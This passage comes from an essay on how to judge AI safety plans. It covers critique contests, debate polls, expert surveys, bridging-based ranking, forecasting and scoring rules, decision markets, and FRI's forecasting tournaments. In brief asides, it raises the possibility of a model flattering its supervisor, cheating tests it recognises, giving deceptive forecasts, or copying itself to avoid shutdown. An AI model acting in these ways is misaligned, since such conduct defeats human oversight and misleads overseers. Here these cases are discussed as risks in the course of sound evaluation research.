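All 20 users agree that Plan X has a fatal flaw, but it still easily beats Plan Y because they also agree that it has three small merits. Subtracting flaws from merits is the wrong way to score plans, because if a flaw has a 90% chance of being real and fatal, the plan has at most a 10% chance of working, however many merits it has. It would be better to ask users how likely each flaw is to defeat the plan, and to keep a plan off the top of the list until its author has answered the serious ones.

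Giving some users more weight is sensible if they are more often right. For independent voters choosing between two equally likely answers, Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that the best weight is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's probability of being right. A voter who is right 90% of the time should count about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. But AI-Plans has no record of how often users were right, so it weights their votes by their past popularity. A user who posts what earlier voters already believe gains voting weight and can then reward others who do the same. Kumar worried about a cruder version, in which friends upvote one another, and considered reducing the weight of votes between users whose votes were closely correlated. That could catch collusion, but it would also penalise people who agree because they are both right.

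Ruby, a commenter from the forum LessWrong, expected other problems. The site needed voters with good judgement before its votes could identify anyone with good judgement. Some plans also take hours of conversation with their authors to understand, and many criticisms would therefore miss the point. And if a critic says that a plan's assumption may be false, the right response is often to investigate the assumption, which a system of plans and revised plans doesn't provide for. Kumar replied that a serious plan should be clear to its readers, and that a critic who finds it unclear has identified a real weakness. He is right about plans that ask for public support, but the score still doesn't distinguish a sound objection from a misreading that gets as many votes.

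The best feature of Kumar's design is that it carries criticisms over from one version of a plan to the next. An author who revises a plan selects the criticisms that the new version is meant to answer, and the site automatically keeps all the others, so authors can't get rid of an awkward objection just by publishing a new version.

The site had too little activity for its scores to mean much. In January 2024 it reported over 100 plans and over 150 critiques, or about one and a half per plan. A plan's rank could depend on whether one particular person happened to read it.

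### The critique contests

AI-Plans also held contests with prizes for critiques. The first, in August 2023, offered $500, and AI-Plans said it would judge entries on accuracy, precision, communication, evidence and novelty. Participants produced more than 40 critiques, and Kumar then publicly asked for help judging the final 11. The second contest had a $1,000 prize fund and drew over 70 submissions.

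The third took place in December 2023 and had two stages. In the first, AI-Plans paid up to $100 to whoever added the most critiques, not counting those with a negative vote total. In the second, participants worked in pairs. One argued that a particular strength or vulnerability was real while the other argued that it wasn't, and the next day they swapped sides before writing it up. A participant who knew less about the subject could therefore reuse a better-informed opponent's arguments and see how the opponent answered them. The top prize for this stage was $400.

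The judges saw the entries without names, and AI-Plans' *Review of Alignment Plan Critiques* published their scores and comments. The judges were Nate Soares of MIRI, Ramana Kumar of DeepMind, Peter Park of MIT, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French group EffiSciences, and an anonymous researcher at a major laboratory. These are their scores out of ten for the accuracy of four critiques, except that Soares usually gave a single overall rating:

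| Proposal criticised | Prize | Ramana Kumar | Park | Segerie | Soares | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way to train models directly on people's preferences | First | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| *Cyborgism*, on using language models to extend researchers' own thinking | Second | – | 9.5 | 7 | 5 | – |
| OpenAI's experiments on training strong models with weak ones | Third | 9 | – | 7 | 2 | 4 |
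| A proposal to build only AI that people can prove safe | None | – | – | 8.5 | 0 | – |

The disagreement was mostly about substance. The last critique argued that a mathematical proof can't capture everything in the real world. Segerie thought this was a good objection, but Soares thought it was the wrong one. In his view, no statement about a highly capable AI would convince people it was safe, even if they proved it. This objection is more basic than the entry's, so the contest's most important criticism of this plan came from a judge.

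Judges also disagreed about critiques of the OpenAI experiments. One entrant, Tetraspace, objected that a model might learn to flatter its supervisor instead of being honest, which is the human simulator problem from ARC's game. Soares rated this objection slightly above the critique that won third prize because it came closer to the main difficulty. The anonymous judge rated it lower because it relied on concepts the judge considered vague and wrong for the question, but also found the prize-winning critique far too pessimistic. In OpenAI's results, the strong model didn't simply copy the weak one's mistakes, which the judge took as a substantial reason to worry less about human simulators.

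AI-Plans turned all this into averages, which hid most of it. The mean weighted clear writing as heavily as accuracy, and a judge who gave two scores counted twice as much as Soares, who gave one. The critique about proofs got 5.5. It would have got 4.1 if each judge had counted equally, but neither figure describes what either judge thought. The ranking was also inconsistent. The critique that won third prize had a mean of 6.3, while two by another entrant had 6.4 and 6.7.

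The second prize went to NicholasKees and Janus for criticising their own plan, *Cyborgism*. Authors often know where a plan is weak, and a prize gives them a reason to admit it. But, as Schneier observed of ciphers, they are bad at finding the weaknesses they missed while writing it.

None of this seems to have changed anyone's plan. AI-Plans told funders that several researchers had found the site useful, for example to discover papers or get feedback, but it named no plan that an author had changed because of a critique. The contests were tiny compared with ARC's, so they are weak evidence about what a well-funded contest could achieve.

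AI-Plans has since moved on to other work. It held a hackathon on testing AI alignment (2025) with 159 attendees, and later a weekend event that paired lawyers with technical experts to work out who is responsible when AI causes harm. Kumar, in *Kabir Kumar's Shortform*, describes making courses to help companies' lawyers sue AI companies and negotiate better contracts with them, and calls alignment research a much lower priority. He hopes lawsuits will make it harder for AI companies to raise money.

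### Counting changed minds

Holding a vote before and after a debate at least ensures that voters have heard both sides by the second vote. Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held such a debate in June 2023 on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Two AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, argued that it does, and two others, Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, argued that it doesn't. The team that gains votes between the two polls wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

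Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed, according to Karl von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Ninety-two percent said they might change their minds. The organisers first showed a final result of 61% to 39%, then corrected it to 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, although nearly two thirds of voters still agreed with their opponents.

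Even that small swing may not be real. The voting system broke down, so the organisers collected the final votes by email, and it is unknown how many people replied. If 60% of those who disagreed with the motion replied but only 53% of those who agreed did, the result would have been 64% to 36% without anyone changing their mind.

An article summary that Munk Debates (2023) posted said that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but 3% was the net swing, which can be smaller than the share of people who switched sides. If 20% of the audience had switched to LeCun and Mitchell's side and 17% had switched away from it, the net swing would also have been three points.

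The scoring rule also gives the less popular side more room to gain. Bengio and Tegmark could have added at most 33 percentage points, and their opponents 67. And people can change their minds for reasons that have little to do with who argued better. Von Wendt, who sided firmly with Bengio and Tegmark, speculated that Mitchell's outright dismissal of the danger made LeCun look moderate. A commenter who thought LeCun and Mitchell made the best points still moved towards Bengio, mostly because LeCun and Mitchell had only made points the commenter already accepted. That is a reasonable way to update, but it means a team can lose votes because its arguments are already well known.

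The Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, has held week-long debates in this format since 2024. Readers mark how much they agree or disagree with a statement on a slider, read posts written for the debate, and move their marker if they change their minds. One debate was about whether the welfare of AI systems should be a priority. Another compared preventing human extinction with improving the futures in which humanity survives.

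A slider can show small changes of opinion, and because people vote from an account, the organisers can compare each person's first and last positions. This avoids the confusion over Munk's three points. But the voters are self-selected and have read many of the same things, and the statements have been about priorities rather than plans. To judge a plan this way, the organisers could use separate sliders for adoption, execution and sufficiency, and ask anyone who moved a marker to name the argument that persuaded them. The list of arguments would be more useful than the average position, because people outside the forum could check them.

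### Asking experts to rate safety measures

Researchers who survey experts choose their voters more carefully. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts what companies trying to build AGI should do. The 51 who replied came from AI companies, universities and civil society. Ninety-eight percent of them agreed that the companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit it, use red teams and restrict how people use it.

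This agreement is impressive, but it is about what companies should do, and a person can support an outside audit while doubting that it would catch a deceptive model. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Risto Uuk and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the question of whether measures work. It asked 76 experts how effective 27 measures would be against four kinds of risk, and whether the measures were technically feasible. The experts came from AI safety and from fields such as critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

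The experts favored three measures most: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit models before release, and assessing risks before release. More than 60% agreed that each would be effective in all four areas, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination of measures.

Those results are useful to someone drafting a regulation, but they reveal little about whole plans. "Technically feasible" covers part of execution but not adoption, so a measure can score well even if no company would accept it. Measures also interact. An audit is worth more if a regulator can block the release, and a plan with three highly rated measures may still fail if all three depend on tests that a model can recognise and cheat. Uuk and colleagues' question about combinations was a step towards judging plans, but the experts weren't choosing between worked-out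 sequences of actions with named actors.

In a newer survey, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy published in 2025, 53 specialists rated 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability. Nearly all of them considered at least one area both important and tractable. Because there were about twice as many areas as specialists, some of the rankings probably depend on only a few answers.

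Experts who answer a survey may also have taken their opinions from the same essay. People who work on AI safety read the same papers and often helped to write them, so a survey of 76 of them collects far fewer than 76 independent opinions. The range of fields in Uuk and colleagues' survey is therefore a strength. If a specialist in power grids and a specialist in elections both expect audits to help, they are less likely to be repeating the same source than two AI safety researchers would be.

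### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Some voting systems are designed to detect this kind of agreement automatically. In bridging-based ranking, a term that the researcher Aviv Ovadya popularised, an item ranks highly if people who usually disagree with each other approve of it. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, other users rate the notes, and X displays only those that people with different rating histories approve of.

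The algorithm explains each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm finds the values that best fit the whole table of ratings, and it has no data on anyone's politics. People who tend to like the same notes end up with similar viewpoints. If one camp's enthusiasm can explain a note's good ratings, the last term accounts for them. The remainder is the note's helpfulness, and X displays the note if that score is high enough. When a note has few ratings, the algorithm also pulls the score towards zero.

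Suppose 100 people rate two objections to an AI plan as helpful (1) or unhelpful (0). Eighty expect superintelligence soon (viewpoint +1) and 20 don't (viewpoint −1). All 80 rate the first objection helpful, and all 20 rate it unhelpful. Seventy percent of each group rate the second objection helpful.

| | Average rating | Helpfulness | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| First objection | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
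| Second objection | 0.70 | 0.7 | 0 |

To keep the example simple, the helpfulness column includes the overall average, and every rater is equally generous. An ordinary vote ranks the first objection highest. Bridging ranks the second highest, because under bridging the 80 people in the larger camp can't decide the top spot by numbers alone.

There is some evidence that this selects for accuracy. In 2024 Matthew Allen and colleagues checked 205 displayed notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found that 97.5% were accurate. But X never displays most of the notes people write, including many good ones, because they don't win enough support from both camps.

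Bridging should work fairly well for objections that both camps can check. For example, people who fear superintelligence and people who think it is far off could both see that Plan A gave the American government too little reason to act. Bridging would work badly for Soares's objection that people and AI working together on alignment would converge on wrong answers. Hardly anyone who expects alignment to be easy would rate that objection as helpful, so it would rank low, although it could be the flaw that ruins the plan.

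Ranking whole plans this way would be worse, because the easiest way to please both camps is to be vague. A call for responsible international cooperation would probably beat any proposal that specified who had to give up what. The method also needs a lot of data. X can estimate people's viewpoints from a huge number of ratings, but a site with one or two critiques per plan has almost no data for this.

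Having readers from rival camps rate objections could help with the large number that AI models can now produce. X has begun to let AI models write Community Notes, but only people rate them. A site for AI plans could likewise let models propose objections and let these readers decide which ones describe the plan accurately.

### Votes that keep the objections

Prize contests and the site's list of vulnerabilities are good for collecting objections because they give people a reason to write down something specific that an author can answer. The scores attached to them are much less useful. A plan's total on AI-Plans mainly reflects which points readers liked, just as the Munk swing reflects which team gained supporters, and a slider's average mostly reflects who visits the forum. Expert surveys are more useful because they measure opinions about effectiveness directly, but if the published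 results include only percentages, readers can't tell whether the dissenting experts knew something the others didn't.

A site could keep the useful part of voting by asking voters two questions about each criticism and hiding the answers until voting closes. The first is whether the criticism describes the plan correctly. Most careful readers can answer that, and bridging would help remove partisan misreadings. The second is how likely the plan is to fail if the criticism is right. For this question, the site should show how much the answers vary and publish the reasons for the extreme ones, since a single voter who answers 90% may have seen something the others missed. A weakness of the second question is that voters lose nothing if their estimates are badly wrong.

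## Forecasting whether a plan would work

In a forecasting contest, each forecaster states probabilities for future events and gets a worse score for estimates that turn out badly wrong. This only works for questions that somebody can eventually settle, and "would this plan work?" is too vague to settle.

### Turning a plan into questions

A good forecasting question has a deadline and names the evidence that will settle it. Questions about a plan usually need a condition as well, since readers want to know what would happen if somebody tried it. The answer is a conditional forecast, a probability for an outcome given that some other event occurs. For *AI 2040: Plan A*, the questions might include these:

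| Part | Question |
|---|---|
| Adoption | Will the United States and China sign, by the end of 2029, a written agreement limiting the computing power each may use to train AI? |
| Execution | If they do, will inspectors from each country have visited at least ten of the other's data centres by the end of 2031? |
| Sufficiency | If the agreement is still in force at the end of 2035, will the world get to the end of 2045 without an AI-caused disaster that kills over a million people? |

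Drafting the questions is useful in itself because it exposes vague promises, such as OpenAI's 20% pledge. But a precise question can fail to measure what matters. For example, inspectors could make all ten visits while someone trained the dangerous model at a secret site. It is therefore better to ask several questions about each part of a plan, including some that resolve within a year or two.

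### The Brier score

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. One who says 50% every time always scores 0.25.

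The rule rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only (p − q)² depends on the stated probability, and it is smallest when p = q. Someone who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming to be certain. If the penalty were just the distance between forecast and outcome, the same person would do better by exaggerating, because the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%.

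Predictions on yes-or-no questions about AI on the forecasting site Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.207, according to Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group. That is slightly better than always answering 50%. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so comparisons are fair only between people who answered the same ones.

### Choosing a reference class

Forecasters often start by asking how similar efforts turned out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed this into reference-class forecasting, partly to counter the planning fallacy. The forecaster picks a class of finished projects, finds the spread of their results, and then adjusts for whatever makes the new project different.

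In *How Big Things Get Done* (2023), Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report results for more than 16,000 projects. About 48% kept to their budgets, 8.5% kept to both budget and schedule, and 0.5% also delivered the benefits their planners had promised. The average cost overrun was 1% for solar power, 39% for rail, 73% for information technology and 120% for nuclear power. So a forecast depends heavily on the choice of reference class, even for projects that engineers understand well.

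Plan A would need a treaty, an inspection service, a building programme and a decade of research, so it belongs to several reference classes. The largest questions may have no reference class. Convergence Analysis points out that there are no past arrivals of transformative AI from which to calculate how often humanity comes through safely.

Parts of a plan are easier to forecast. Plan A's deal has to last about eleven years. Of five past arms-control agreements, the three American treaties with Moscow (on missile defence, 1972; medium-range missiles, 1987; and long-range weapons, New START, 2010) lasted longer than that, and the deals over the nuclear programmes of North Korea (1994) and Iran (2015) didn't. That gives a base rate of 60%, but the rate depends on which agreements are counted. It is 100% for agreements between great powers and 0% for agreements to stop a country developing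 a weapon it doesn't yet have, and an AI deal between the United States and China would fit both descriptions. Five cases are also very few, and because governments signed all of them, they can't be used to estimate whether a deal would be adopted in the first place.

### Why a conditional forecast isn't a causal one

Even a perfectly accurate conditional forecast can mislead someone choosing a plan. Suppose the world has a 30% chance of being cooperative and is otherwise hostile. Governments sign an AI treaty in 80% of cooperative worlds and 10% of hostile ones. Outcomes are good in 90% of cooperative worlds and 40% of hostile ones, with or without a treaty.

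| World | Probability | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, treaty | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.9 |
| Hostile, treaty | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.4 |
| Cooperative, no treaty | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.9 |
| Hostile, no treaty | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.4 |

The correct conditional forecasts are

P(good | treaty) = (0.24 × 0.9 + 0.07 × 0.4) / 0.31 ≈ 0.79

P(good | no treaty) = (0.06 × 0.9 + 0.63 × 0.4) / 0.69 ≈ 0.44

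The treaty has no effect on the outcome. It looks very valuable because a signature is good evidence that the world was already cooperative. If somebody could impose the treaty on every world, the chance of a good outcome would be 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, and it would be the same if they could prevent the treaty everywhere. Statisticians write the probability under an imposed treaty as P(good | do(treaty)) to distinguish it from P(good | treaty), the probability in worlds where the treaty is signed.

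The same error can also make a plan look less useful than it is. If governments would sign a treaty only after a terrible accident, the forecast conditional on a treaty might be pessimistic even though the treaty helped.

One fix is to ask about each kind of world separately. Forecasters would then give 90% for a cooperative world with or without the treaty, and the treaty's apparent benefit would disappear. But someone has to think of the right background factor first, and there may be several. Kokotajlo's 15% chance of catastrophe under Plan A calls for the same caution, since a world willing to adopt Plan A would probably be more careful with AI in other ways.

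### Decision markets

This problem is central to a long argument about decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. A decision market has separate contracts for each option, and traders get their money back on any option that isn't carried out. Hanson would use the prices to choose policies, a system he calls futarchy. In the treaty example, contracts on a good outcome would cost 79 cents with the treaty and 44 cents without it, so following the prices would mean adopting a useless treaty.

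*Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this objection in 2015. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), compared conditional markets to observational studies in medicine, which have the same weakness.

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight later gave an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 if it lands heads, and refunds all trades on the other coin. Coin A is more likely to land heads, but traders should pay more for coin B if they might learn which kind it is before trading closes. They win if it always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses, coin A is flipped instead, and they get a refund. *Manifold becomes a battleground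 for a long-standing debate* recounts that Bolton Bailey set up this market on the site Manifold, and coin B's price rose to 90%.

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that acting on such prices would be a mistake, but thinks organisers can avoid them. The bias arises only when traders set a price, information then comes out, and somebody uses it to decide. He would let people with inside information trade, and would announce the time of the decision just before it is made. If the timing is uncertain, "wait" can be one of the options.

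This would work in the treaty example if traders already knew whether the world was cooperative or hostile. Both contracts would then cost 90 cents in a cooperative world and 40 cents in a hostile one. But a rival government's leaders know the most about its intentions, and they are unlikely to reveal them by trading. Anyone deciding whether to campaign for a treaty also needs an answer years before the governments decide.

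*Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, adds another remedy, which is to reject at random about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass. In the treaty example, this would block 5% of the treaties that governments were ready to sign. The worlds where a treaty was blocked would do as well as the worlds where one was signed, correctly showing that the treaty has no effect. However, an ordinary "no treaty" contract also covers the 69% of worlds where governments never wanted a treaty, so its price would rise only from 44 to 45 cents. A commenter asked whether the contract should count only when the rejection was random. That would give the right answer, but such a contract would have less than a 2% chance of taking effect, and governments would have to discard a finished treaty at random.

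*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that giving the market full control doesn't help, because the market's decision is itself evidence about the state of the world. The essay's example is a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe that such an extravagant proposal could pass only in a boom, they will pay more for contracts that bet on a prosperous future with the bull, and the high price will get the bull approved.

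The essay models this. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, the bull has an 80% chance of being approved in good times and a 20% chance in bad ones, good times are worth 0.5 more than bad times, and the bull itself does 0.1 of harm. The prices would show the bull as a gain of 0.2. Deciding 5% of cases by coin flip would reduce that apparent gain only to 0.185.

However, the model assumes a strong link between approval and good times, so it can't show how strong the link would be in practice. The essay's field evidence is also weak. Traders overrated many car features in Ford's internal markets, which were conditional on Ford testing the features with customers. But Ford may have cancelled those trades, which would also explain the prices. Hanson thinks serious bias is rare and hopes to run laboratory experiments. The critics seem to have the better case on AI treaties, because much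 of the relevant information is secret and arrives late. Dynomight still favours running more conditional markets, if people treat the prices as sceptically as they treat observational statistics.

### What improved analysts' probabilities

Intelligence agencies have a structured method, analysis of competing hypotheses, that is meant to improve judgements of this sort. An analyst lists the possible explanations, rates how well each piece of evidence fits each one, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. Evidence in favour doesn't count, so an explanation with four strong points for it and one strong point against it ranks below an explanation with hardly any support and one weak point against it.

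*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) tested the method on 50 British analysts. The analysts had to estimate how likely it was that a detained person belonged to each of four tribes, using the size of each tribe and 12 characteristics such as age and language. Half had just learned the method and used it, while the other half worked however they liked. The probabilities given by those using the method were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed no sign that the method improved accuracy.

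The method did help analysts recognise which evidence was most informative, but they didn't turn that into better probabilities, perhaps because its rule for combining evidence is so crude. Critics of a plan could fail in the same way if they identified the important objections correctly but then judged the plan by the number of objections.

Simple arithmetic helped much more. The four probabilities should have added up to 100%, but on average they added up to 177% for analysts using the method and 154% for the others. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's answers to add up to 100%, which cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, and averaging those of three analysts was enough to get most of that improvement.

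Some of that gain did not come from the analysts' knowledge, since averaging random answers reduced the error by a similar amount. Averaging pulls extreme numbers towards the middle, which usually reduces error. But averaging the analysts' answers also brought the order of the four tribes closer to correct, which averaging random answers did not do. The analysts in this experiment had all the facts they needed, unlike judges of an AI plan, so averaging may not improve those judges' estimates by the same amount.

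### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast the risk of catastrophes. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier contests. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion, with rewards for persuasive arguments, hardly changed either group's forecasts.

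When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. On four measures of it, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. A plan that scheduled its safeguards by these forecasts would have introduced them too late. Forecasters overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture.

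Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups easily beat members of the public, but individually they didn't beat either assuming that nothing would change or assuming that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. This is a reason for caution when judging an ambitious plan, which is meant to change a trend.

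FRI found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the early questions and how worried they were about extinction. It had hoped that accuracy would show whose views on distant risks to trust, but readers can't yet use track records to choose between the estimates of 0.38% and 3%.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, FRI tried to find out why the two groups disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

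| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even the concerned group's small shift wasn't all due to argument. Of the six members who lowered their estimates, three said this was because policymakers and the public had begun paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain why they still disagreed. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found somewhat more change in a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

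The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluation group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, while no such finding by 2030 would make the concerned group less worried. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between the forecasts of a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

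That is a small effect for a top crux, which suggests that little of the dispute depended on the near future. Both groups gave odds of about 90% that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They also gave similar odds of some very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics expected this by 2450.

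Part of the disagreement was about reference classes. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Neither is obviously wrong, and no one found a way to choose between them by arguing.

The study was small, and its funder, Open Philanthropy, helped to recruit the concerned participants. It is still discouraging for anyone who hopes that longer discussion could settle the differences between Nate Soares and Plan A. The list of cruxes is more useful, because it shows which evidence would be worth collecting and for whom. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to see real demonstrations of AI seeking power or developing lethal technology.

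### How far safeguards lower the risk

FRI has also asked forecasters about particular precautions, which is closer to judging a plan. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing over 100,000 in 2028. These are the median expert's answers:

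| Situation | Chance in the year |
|---|---|
| No special assumption | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies block attempts to get round their models' safeguards, and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

By these estimates, the precautions would remove about nine tenths of the extra risk. That is much more informative than a survey in which most experts agree that a measure is effective. But the last row combines two measures, so it doesn't show which one matters more. Forecasters may also have assumed that a government willing to pass a screening law would be careful in other ways, which would make the law look more effective than it is.

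Nobody will be able to check these numbers directly. Even 47 years with the precautions in place and no such epidemic would favour an annual risk of 0.4% over one of 1.25% by only about three to two.

Related predictions have resolved sooner, and forecasters missed in both directions. Most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters about a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025.

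| Novices who completed all three core tasks | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI | 27% | 5.2% |

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a test and overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. Superforecasters came closest, forecasting 8% and 16%, while virologists forecast 30% and 40%. After learning the results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

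The trial tested how much AI helps people, not how well safeguards limit that help, and current models are far stronger than the ones it used. But random assignment let it measure cause and effect, which conditional forecasts can't do by themselves. A similar trial could compare models with and without a safeguard, and forecasters could predict the result beforehand.

The newest survey from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers a wider range of harms. The experts and superforecasters surveyed in May and June 2026 thought a major AI-driven harm was more likely than not by 2050. FRI asked many questions separately for different speeds of AI progress, to estimate how much risk rapid progress adds. It says this method only partially identifies the added risk. That caution is right, since worlds with faster progress may differ in other ways too.

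### AI forecasters

Expert panels are slow and expensive, and AI can now do much of their work. In July 2026, FRI reported that AI had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's ongoing test of forecasters. For the first time, one AI system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets.

Dominus (2026) points out in *The copier line* that forecasters receive the current price on these market questions. By August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and none had clearly beaten that price after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median hadn't either. Parity with the superforecasters on these questions may therefore show mainly that both groups can use a market price well.

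Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the dispute. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, objects that FRI compared AI with a fixed set of human forecasts, although superforecasters normally work in teams and update their answers. The complaint is fair, and a contest against such teams would be a better test.

The main attraction of using AI forecasters to judge plans is that they could estimate a plan's chances under hundreds of small variations overnight. They may be much worse at this than at questions that resolve soon enough for someone to score the forecasts. No prediction market offers a useful price on whether alignment research will succeed by 2038. A forecast of whether tests would catch a deceptive AI is also weak evidence if the model that made it might be deceptive.

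### Questions nobody will score

Forecasts on some of the most important questions about a plan can't be scored in time to be useful, or can't be scored at all. A question about 2045 will resolve too late to help anyone choose a plan in 2026. A forecast conditional on a plan's adoption will never be scored if nobody adopts the plan, and Plan A estimates at least an 80% chance that nobody will adopt it.

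The Brier score doesn't reward honest forecasts of the worst outcomes. If a catastrophe would leave nobody to score the forecasts, forecasters receive a score only when it doesn't happen, so they do best by saying 0%, whatever they believe.

FRI's 2022 tournament partly got around this by rewarding participants for predicting what other forecasters would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. This gives people a reason to think hard about a distant question, and organisers can pay them immediately. However, it rewards agreement, so forecasters who all make the same mistake score as well as they would if they were all right.

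### Finding faults and weighing them

A plan's author can't tell from a probability what to change. A forecaster who gives a treaty a 30% chance may have no idea how to raise it to 40%, while a good breaker can describe a secret data centre that inspectors would miss. But the breaker's story sounds much the same whether its probability is 1% or 60%, so we can't assume that a plan with two known faults is safer than one with twenty.

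Critics and forecasters can therefore divide the work. Critics find the faults, and forecasters estimate how likely each one is to be real and how much damage it would do. Suppose they assess two objections to a treaty:

| Objection | Chance that it is right | Loss in the plan's chance of success if it is | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors will be too slow to count the chips | 60% | 5 points | 3 points |
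| Researchers will agree on a wrong solution to alignment | 15% | 60 points | 9 points |

The objection about inspectors is easier to prove and would probably take up most of a debate, but the objection about alignment matters three times as much. Forecasters can also assess a repair to the plan by estimating the plan's chance of success with and without it, but somebody else has to think of the repair first. Convergence Analysis similarly recommends combining forecasting with scenario writing, in which planners first explore several futures to find out which questions are worth forecasting.

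The 60% estimate deserves more trust than the 15% estimate, because engineers could time a trial inspection next month to check whether it is reasonable. Nobody has a track record of predicting when a research field will agree on a wrong answer, so the 15% could easily be 5% or 50%. At 5%, the two objections would matter equally.

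## Written safety arguments reviewed by outsiders

In most disputes over a plan, the critics have to find the flaw, but some dangerous industries require the company to argue that its plan is safe enough. A company that wants to run an oil platform in British waters must first submit a written argument for the platform's safety, called a safety case, which the regulator can reject. AI companies have begun to publish documents that resemble safety cases.

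### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. It also specifies which system the claim covers, who will use the system, with what protections, and for how long. For example, a case for a model that answers homework questions doesn't cover the same model running a company's servers.

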